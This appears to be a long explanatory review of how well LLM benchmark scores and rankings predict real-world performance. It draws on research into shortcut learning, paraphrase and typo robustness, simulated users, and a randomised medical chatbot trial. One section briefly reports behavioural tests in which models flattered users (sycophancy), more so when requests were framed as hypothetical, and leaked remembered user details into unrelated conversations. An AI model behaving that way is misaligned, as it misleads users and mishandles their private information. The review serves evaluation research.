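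The adapted models seem to have kept a difference in quality that existed before the extra training, rather than simply becoming more alike. The researchers measured how well each base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, predicted ordinary text before that training. This measure agreed well with the models' ranks afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

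*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gain in agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks without using training examples. Its method also largely preserved two rankings that already agreed.

These results mean that almost any of the benchmarks would help a company choose a model to adapt to its own task. The pharmacy plans to use its model as released, so the original agreement of 0.52 is more relevant. Both figures come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and mostly from multiple-choice benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also note that some commercial providers make it difficult for outsiders to adapt their models.

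### Equal scores from different rules

Even models trained in the same way can behave differently on new inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final component and the order in which they received the training examples. On a test with examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items on average.

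The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the right answer for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", since the first doesn't imply the second. On items with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

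A rule that compares words and a rule that tracks who did what to whom give the same answer on most familiar items. Training rewards correct answers, so it does little to favor one rule over the other, and chance details such as the order of the examples can determine which rule a copy of the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this situation, called underspecification, as a general problem for the field. Only items on which the rules give different answers can show which one a copy has learned.

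The pharmacy could face the same problem. Suppose one model calculates a safe dose from the tablet's actual strength, while another always assumes the most common strength. If every test question is about tablets of the common strength, both models will answer every question correctly. But if a customer has stronger tablets, the first model will recommend a safe dose and the second will recommend a dangerously high one.

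A buyer can still learn something from equal scores. The copies performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of item in HANS. The large differences appeared on new items for which the rules that the copies had learned gave different answers.

McCoy and colleagues' results are also compatible with the straight lines in the image experiments. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and most of their new images did not target a particular shortcut. The BERT copies scored nearly the same on the familiar test, so their order on HANS depended on differences in the rules they had learned. A buyer choosing among the best current models is often comparing models that are nearly equal too.

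### Shortcuts that reverse a ranking

Shortcuts can reverse model rankings, as well as separate models that did equally well on the familiar test. A model that leads on that test because it relies more heavily on a shortcut may do worst where the shortcut fails. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar inputs negatively correlated with accuracy on new ones.

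Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such reversals in datasets where the overall ranking carries over. In one experiment, 1,800 models learned to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, and the researchers tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to search for a large subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. They found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

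A made-up example with two models shows how a ranking can hold overall but reverse on most of the images.

| Share of new images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 80% correct | 82% correct |
| 23% | 95% correct | 65% correct |
| All | 83.5% correct | 78.1% correct |

Model A leads overall because it does much better than Model B on the smaller group and only slightly worse on the larger one. A hospital whose patients mostly resemble the larger group should choose Model B.

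To avoid finding a pattern in noise, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one set of models and measured the final correlation on others. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was only weakly positive for the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. In the X-ray data, models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged space between the lungs.

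The subset on which the ranking reversed was nearly half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a collection of drawings and other pictures. The search also used the results to find the worst case, and a real hospital might never receive such a mix of patients. A fairer test would choose a feature such as pleural disease in advance and check the ranking on new images.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers a reason why model rankings look so stable in published comparisons. It derives the conditions under which new data reveal that a model relies on a harmful shortcut, and shows that when those conditions hold, models' accuracies on familiar and new data no longer fall on a straight line. Most of the leading datasets it audits still produce the line, which suggests that the shortcuts still work on their new data. If so, the line is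 real but comes mostly from changes in the data that do not test the models' reliance on shortcuts.

### A competition with hidden tasks

The image and BERT experiments used models that answer in a single step. There is less evidence about agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in industrial maintenance, with tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment and generating work orders. Of the 149 teams that registered, only about 24 scored above zero.

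Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could change how the system drew up a plan in the planning track, and how it carried one out in the execution track. They received public scores on 11 scenarios and could submit repeatedly. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about kinds of equipment that were not in the public ones.

| | Planning | Execution |
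|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Rankings can carry over even when scores drop. In planning, the order of the entries carried over fairly well, although their hidden scores were on average 11.3 points lower than their public scores.

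Part of the drop may come from how entries were chosen. A team's best public score out of many attempts probably includes some luck, which would not repeat even on other scenarios of the same kind. The hidden planning scenarios may also have been harder.

The execution track seems to show the opposite pattern, with a stable average score but an unstable ranking. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores are no help in predicting hidden performance, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to +0.45 for the correlation and calls the result "suggestive only". The interval includes both moderately positive and strongly negative correlations.

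Each of the 11 scenarios is worth about 9 percentage points. If an agent's true success rate is 55% and the scenarios are independent, its score has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/11), or about 15 points. The execution entry with the best public score fell from 73% to 45%, a difference of three scenarios, and two others rose from 45% to 64%, a difference of two. The 13 entries had only five different public scores, so many were tied. The scores measured the teams' real order so poorly that the correlation could be near zero even if that order carried over perfectly.

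The final ranking also depended on scoring decisions. The organisers combined several scores but left one on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Either correcting the scale or giving the two tracks equal weight would have swapped the top two teams.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by how well their order carries over, with explicit thresholds for rank stability. It also cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks that found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between benchmarks. These suggest that the order of agents usually carries over in part, and that how much depends heavily on which two benchmarks are compared.

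### Why the top places change so easily

Rankings of the best models are less stable than rankings of all models. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, explains part of the reason using effective dimensionality, which estimates how many separate things a set of benchmarks measures. The formula is

d = k²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²).

Here k is the number of benchmarks, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between them. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in scores lies along one independent direction. For two benchmarks with correlation r, the formula reduces to d = 2/(1 + r²). The effective dimensionality d is 2 if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. With r = 0.9, it is about 1.1, so the second benchmark adds little.

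Wang calculated effective dimensionality for three collections of language model benchmarks.

| Collection | Benchmarks | All models | Top half of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Extended collection | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

Across all models, the main difference is in general strength, so almost any benchmark ranks them in roughly the same order. Models in the top half are closer in general strength, so their order depends more on particular strengths. One may be better at mathematics and another at following instructions, so the choice of benchmarks has a large effect on which model comes first.

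Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random 500 times, each time into six visible and six held-out ones. The leading model changed in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five models changed.

The visible benchmarks identified good models, even though they rarely identified the best one. With 148 models in the top half, two unrelated rankings would share a leader less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% here. They would also share fewer than one of their top five models on average, compared with about two here. The top two models were only about 0.07 standard deviations apart, and models that close swap places easily. Choosing the worse of two such models makes little difference to average performance, though it may matter a lot in a region where they differ.

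Wang also derives a limit on what benchmark scores can distinguish. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the paper treats the ranking of any two models less than 21.2 standardised units apart as indeterminate. But by the paper's own measure of spread, no two of the leaderboard's models can be more than about 10 units apart. Even the best and worst would be indistinguishable, so the limit is too loose to guide a choice. More usefully, Wang suggests that evaluators report groups of models that the evidence cannot separate, instead of a single winner. One version of this approach split the top 20 models in the extended collection into two groups of ten.

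### Predicting a new model from a few items

Evaluators can also try to predict results on items they have not run. In benchmark prediction, they run a new model on a small part of a benchmark and use earlier models' complete results to estimate its full score. For example, if earlier models that solved items 3 and 8 usually solved item 20 too, a new model that solves items 3 and 8 will probably also solve it.

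*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the items, using 19 benchmarks. A simple method, which takes a random sample of items and fits a regression to earlier models' results, beat most of the more elaborate ones. All the existing methods worked best when the new model resembled the earlier models, and their accuracy fell sharply when the new model was stronger than any earlier one. In that case, none of them consistently did better than the new model's plain average on a random sample of items.

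Suppose, as an extreme case, that every earlier model failed the hardest 100 items in a benchmark. Their results don't show which of those items a stronger model will solve first, or which easier items would predict its success. A regression fitted to those results will tend to predict failure on all 100. This is a serious weakness, because developers most need predictions for models stronger than the existing ones.

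Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's own method builds on augmented inverse propensity weighting, a statistical technique that measures a prediction's error on the sampled items and corrects for it. Suppose the regression predicts that a new model will score 60% on the whole benchmark and 62% on the sample, but the model actually scores 78% on the sample. The prediction for the sample was 16 points too low, so the method adds 16 points to the prediction for the whole benchmark, giving 76%. Their method consistently beat the plain average, though usually by a modest amount. The correction works because the sample is drawn at random from the same benchmark, so, like reweighting, it cannot help with an unsampled region.

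### Predicting from other languages and from what items demand

Similarity between languages is easier to measure than similarity between most kinds of input, because linguists have recorded the grammar, sounds and family relationships of thousands of languages. In *LITMUS (RE)AGENT*, Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts how a model will perform in a language for which it has no test result. It searches research papers for related results, calculates how similar the languages are, and can fit regressions to what it finds.

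Mittal and colleagues tested the system on 1,500 questions about six kinds of task, such as translation and writing code. They withheld some of the papers, so the system had to infer many of the results instead of looking them up. On a scale of 0 to 100, its numerical predictions were off by about 10 points on average. The average error was 11.7 points when the only results it had for the same family of models were in very different languages. Errors varied more by task, averaging about 5 points for summarising text and 20 for mathematical reasoning.

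The missing language explains only part of the error, because the system's average error was still 9.4 points when it had access to results for the right language and model family. It may have found the wrong result or one from a different version of the model.

The system did much worse at comparisons. It correctly answered 21.6% of questions such as which model scores highest at summarising text in Kirundi, although this was the best overall result among the six systems in the study. Some of these questions have many possible answers, so the figure can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two models. But errors of about 10 points are large enough to put two similar models in the wrong order. For the pharmacy, such a forecast could show whether Polish is likely to be a serious problem. It would be a poor basis for choosing between models that scored 92% and 84% in English,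 unless it was wrong by similar amounts in the same direction for both.

Another approach is to rate each test question by what it demands of a model, such as how much arithmetic, specialist knowledge and reading it requires. Evaluators then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as each rating rises. To forecast results on new inputs, they rate those inputs in the same way and apply the estimated relationship. This can work for a new subject if its questions combine kinds and levels of demand that the test included.

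The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the evaluators listed the demands that new inputs make on the model. To answer a hurried message about paracetamol, the pharmacy's model must notice that the customer has not given the tablets' strength. If the evaluators did not rate questions for missing facts, the message will look like an easy question about a common medicine. If they did, they would still need some test questions that leave out a fact, to measure how well the model detects the omission.

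## Test prompts compared with the messages people write

The pharmacy's test questions include the facts needed for a safe answer, but customers writing in a hurry often leave them out. The test could cover every medicine in the shop and still contain no message like the ones customers send.

### Where the wording of test prompts comes from

Automatic marking works best when a question has one correct answer, so test writers who notice that a draft question could mean two things add the missing fact or drop the question. This makes the marking fairer but leaves the test less like real messages. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two things a model would attend to first. It asks about rain falling on a watercolour and on "a healthy adult English springer spaniel dressed in its regular waterproof walking coat". Each detail removes a reason to worry about the dog,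 but someone whose dog and painting were both getting wet would probably mention none of them.

Models often write test prompts too. Developers who don't reuse real conversations may ask a model to draft new prompts, reword old ones or play the customer in a test conversation. The resulting text tends to read like other model output, with full sentences, standard spelling and the facts in a sensible order.

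Even prompts that imitate patients can read like case notes. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, criticise a set of test messages in which supposed patients give exact symptom durations, count their inhaler uses and set out their medical histories in order. They argue that whoever wrote the messages had already done the thinking required for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first account and the organised case in a benchmark. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal benchmarks and people who go to court without a lawyer.

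Test prompts differ from real messages in three ways that are easy to confuse. For example, a test might include the prompt, "What is the maximum daily dose of 500 mg paracetamol tablets for an adult?"

- *Surface wording.* A customer writes "500mg paracetamol, im an adult, whats the most i can have in a day". The facts are the same, and so is the correct answer.
- *Missing information.* A customer writes, in perfect English, "How many of these tablets may I take today?" The model can't answer safely without asking which tablets they are.
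- *The course of the conversation.* The model asks, the customer replies "the white ones", and after two more messages the customer misreads a correct answer. No single prompt can represent this, however realistic its wording.

A forecast needs a different linking assumption for each way that test prompts differ from the messages people write. For wording, the forecaster assumes that the model treats two versions of a request alike. For missing information, the forecaster assumes that the model detects what is absent. For conversations, the forecaster must also assume something about what people will do with the replies.

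### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

Surface wording is the easiest difference to study, because researchers can reword a benchmark and keep its answer key. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, although the averages may not cover exactly the same questions. On MMLU, 28 of the models did better with the original wording than with typical random mixes of the versions, five did about equally well and one did worse.

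Paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' rankings much less than their scores. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so more than 95% of model pairs kept their order. This is partly because the chosen models differed widely, with average scores from 87% down to 24%, which is about what guessing would give. As with other rankings, the order of the strongest models is likely to be less stable.

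The average score also hides many changes in individual answers. When given six versions of each question, models gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes partly cancelled out in the score. A customer who sends only one version may get a correct or incorrect reply depending on its wording.

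The scores may be lower because the models handle unfamiliar wording badly, or because they saw the original questions in training and partly remembered the answers. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that memory contributed, since the drop tended to appear in more models on older benchmarks, but the correlation across only six benchmarks was weak and not statistically significant. If memory is the cause, the paraphrased score better predicts how the models will perform for customers, who don't use the benchmarks' wording.

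A model wrote the paraphrases in tidy prose, so the experiment varied the wording more than the register. Some paraphrases may also have changed a question's meaning, and Lunardi and colleagues planned further manual checks.

Other research has found less stable rankings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of work on sensitivity to wording, cites an experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues in which paraphrasing changed the order of 20 models across 39 tasks. The two results can both be right because the experiments reworded different text. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction for a whole task, so a wording that suited one model could help it on every item. Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately, which let lucky and unlucky wordings cancel out. The pharmacy has both kinds of text, since its system prompt accompanies every message and its customers each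 write in their own way.

### Typos, second-language English and casual speech

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested a task the pharmacy might need, sorting messages by what the sender wants. Among 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, converting the text to lower case did no measurable harm, and removing punctuation did almost none. Typos did the most damage, and some models lost far more accuracy than others. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 percentage points when the messages contained typos. The later Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, though that figure comes from a single random set of typos and might be somewhat different with another set. One of DeepSeek's small models lost 25.9 points. Tests on clean text alone would not have revealed these differences to a buyer.

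Phrasing typical of second-language speakers lowered accuracy more than typos did in one test of everyday reasoning. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) varied the two features separately on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. The phrasing alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points, and typos alone by about 3. Together, at a typo rate of 0.7, they lowered it by between 13 points (for French speakers' English) and 16 (for Arabic and Spanish speakers').

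*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling, and it treats a noise intensity of 0.3 on its own scale as closest to real users' text. Experiments with much heavier noise show that a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail with ordinary customers.

Rewriting a prompt in a different register can also remove facts by accident. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) used a small model to rewrite benchmark questions as casual speech. Accuracy fell reliably in 21 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and rose reliably in one. Filler words explained part of the fall. Adding them to the original questions lowered a Llama model's accuracy to 54.9%, almost the same as its 54.7% on the casual versions, but barely affected Microsoft's Phi-4. Removing the fillers from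 the casual versions did not restore accuracy, which tended to be higher when more of the original text had survived. Some rewrites may have lost a number or condition that the answer depended on, in which case the experiment measured the effect of missing information as well as casual wording.

### Rewording tests of behaviour

The tests described so far have right answers. Other evaluations test for undesirable behaviour, such as flattering the user, and a few researchers have checked whether those results depend on how the prompts are worded.

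*PersistBench* (2026) measures how models misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing it into unrelated conversations. Paraphrasing 50 test prompts changed the rate of this kind of leak from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are net changes of one, three and four prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports a larger check, with 262 paraphrases and four runs of each, and found no statistically reliable change in the choices of any of its four models. The check excluded every paraphrase that either of two judges found faulty, so the result applies to careful rewrites and may not extend to carelessly written messages.

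Results can also be too noisy to interpret. In mid-2026 a small team spent five days rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It applied 26 variations in formatting, tone and framing to seven base prompts and ran them on 14 models. Most variations had no consistent effect across models and tests, and stronger models' scores were not clearly more stable. The variation that stood out was presenting a request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic, especially weaker ones. Rewording also changed scores on the sycophancy test more than repeating the same prompt did. But the project used only two or three base prompts per test and ran each variation four times, which was too little data to establish much about any one kind of wording.

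### Whether newer models are less sensitive to wording

Early results showed that changes to a prompt could greatly affect performance. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2023 benchmark, PromptRobust, on which small errors in the prompt lowered performance by roughly 20% to 33%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, also from 2023. By comparison, the steadiness of recent models in the two behavioural tests looks like great progress.

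Those numbers don't form a trend because they come from different tasks and different kinds of rewording. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative, but their results are mixed. Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency of answers among the models they tested above 15 billion parameters. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes from French prompts and added typos. Under heavy changes, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers also became less reliable, and this problem was not consistently smaller in larger models.

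There is also contrary evidence. *Brittlebench* (2026) found commercial frontier models similarly susceptible to changes in the prompt, despite their higher average scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that judge a robot's performance from images and a written instruction. In two model families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction. Reasoning first made GPT-5.1 steadier but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

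Models have probably become less sensitive to ordinary errors in prompts on familiar question-answering tasks. Part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, since a model that answers a question easily is more likely to also answer a clumsily written version correctly. The evidence does not justify assuming that the newest model is insensitive to such errors on a new task. The pharmacy could check this with little effort by having staff rewrite 100 of its questions in customers' style, keeping every fact intact, and comparing the model's scores on the two versions.

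### Simulated users

To test whole conversations, evaluators often have a model play the user. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the model playing the user receives a written goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent under test talks with the simulated user and uses tools to update a database. An automatic check then compares the final database with the expected one.

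Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the simulators' place. They recruited 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, which let the researchers measure how much people differ from one another. The simulators differed from people in four ways:

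- *Style.* Simulators were wordier and more polite. GPT-4o used polite language in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0%.
- *Information.* Simulators tended to supply the details at once. UserLM-8b, a model specially trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers) per turn, while people gave 2.6.
- *Clarification.* GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns and UserLM-8b in 3.0%. The rate for people was 7.3%.
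- *Reactions to trouble.* People complained, whereas simulators were more likely to change approach politely. GPT-4o did so in 19.1% of turns and people in 8.4%. The researchers counted phrases in all turns, so these rates don't isolate reactions to an agent's actual mistakes.

To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues first compare each feature's rate among simulated turns, M, with its rate among people's turns, H:

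similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H).

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48. The overall score is the mean of six components. Four of them are the average similarities in each area. The fifth compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent, and the sixth compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people at similar levels of task difficulty. The table shows the overall score for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator.

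| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to trouble | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Most of the overall gap comes from style and ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 came within 4 points of the human figure for agreement on success rates. A simulator can therefore sound quite unlike a customer and still give a reasonable estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

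The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the agent rarely has to extract a missing detail or deal with an impatient customer. The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with the four simulators specially trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the role-play instructions, so a lower success rate does not show that a simulator is realistic.

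Better instructions may not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more like people's. But in a trial of 50 tasks, its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its agreement with people on success rates also fell.

These findings mainly concern predictions of how well an agent performs. The main comparison used one agent, so it doesn't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly. For example, if one agent was especially good at drawing out missing details, a simulator that supplied them at once would hide that agent's advantage. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

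In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the simulated user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The average simulated success rate on these tasks was 50% by design. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, but the gap was much larger at some levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks with 0% simulated success, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success.

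Selection explains some of the first discrepancy. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing it five times in a row, so tasks with no successes in five runs will include some that the agent can sometimes complete. Repeating those tasks with the same simulator would probably have produced a few successes too. Selection does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% so easily.

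The agent in this study also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of tasks) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant. A test with one standard simulated user would give a single success rate for all these groups.

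Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's task errors and too little on misunderstandings with customers.

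### The Oxford trial

The most detailed evidence on conversations comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, which tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched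 the internet or relied on what they knew. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, used their assigned method, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

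| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

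The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups were about equal at choosing a course of action. The models averaged only 56.3% on that task when tested alone, so their users' scores had less room to fall below theirs. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

The table shows two separate drops in success at naming conditions. The first occurred before or during the model's reply. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the case, and another gave a partial American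 phone number along with Australia's emergency number.

Wording may have mattered too. Two participants described the bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that only the first had written "the worst headache I've ever had". Doctors treat that phrase as a warning sign, so the model may have been responding to a real difference in information. Its replies also vary between runs, so we can't tell from one pair of conversations whether the wording changed the advice.

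The second loss came after the model had given a relevant suggestion. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. For GPT-4o, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at least 47% of the participants who received a relevant suggestion must have left it out.

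Only the first loss concerns how the model behaves on new inputs. The second concerns whether people benefit from what the model writes, which depends partly on how clearly it presents its suggestions. An evaluator who wants to predict the content of replies should compare the 94.9% with the 66% to 73% in the second row, while a health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot should look at the final answers.

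### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models' exam scores were higher than their users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30, and at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' accuracy.

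For the second test, the researchers replaced each participant with a model acting as a patient and ran 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both better than people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or none did.

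The simulated results were poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action with GPT-4o, people scored about 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, with a wide margin of error. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no detectable relationship to people's scores with any of the models.

These comparisons test whether a score predicts which scenarios will go badly. The trial included only three models, so it provides much weaker evidence about whether a score predicts which model will do best. When tested alone, Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often and Command R+ least often, but in conversation Command R+ named them most often. The conversation figures each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so this apparent change in ranking may be due to chance.

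### Objections to the trial

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups that all played the same patient roles, so role-play alone cannot explain why the control group named more conditions. But role-play may have changed how people used a chatbot. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people might ask differently about their own health. Real patients can answer follow-up questions that no script covers, which should help, but they may also be frightened and have no written list of symptoms to consult, which could make their messages less complete than those in the trial. The trial could therefore overstate or understate how well real patients would do with a chatbot.

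CNA reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from user error. This matters for assigning blame, and it means the trial doesn't show that the models lacked medical knowledge. But a forecast of how a model will perform in use has to include the omissions people predictably make, because their messages are the inputs the model will receive. Doctors face the same problem and learn to ask for what patients leave out.

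The strongest objection is that the trial tested old models. It ran from August to October 2024, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that current models answer health questions significantly better. A co-author of the trial replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. In one study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

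Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this figure reflects the format of the test. The original prompts required the model to choose one of four letters and use only the information in the message, and they discouraged clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro's team tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios of its own. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models received patient-style messages and replied freely.

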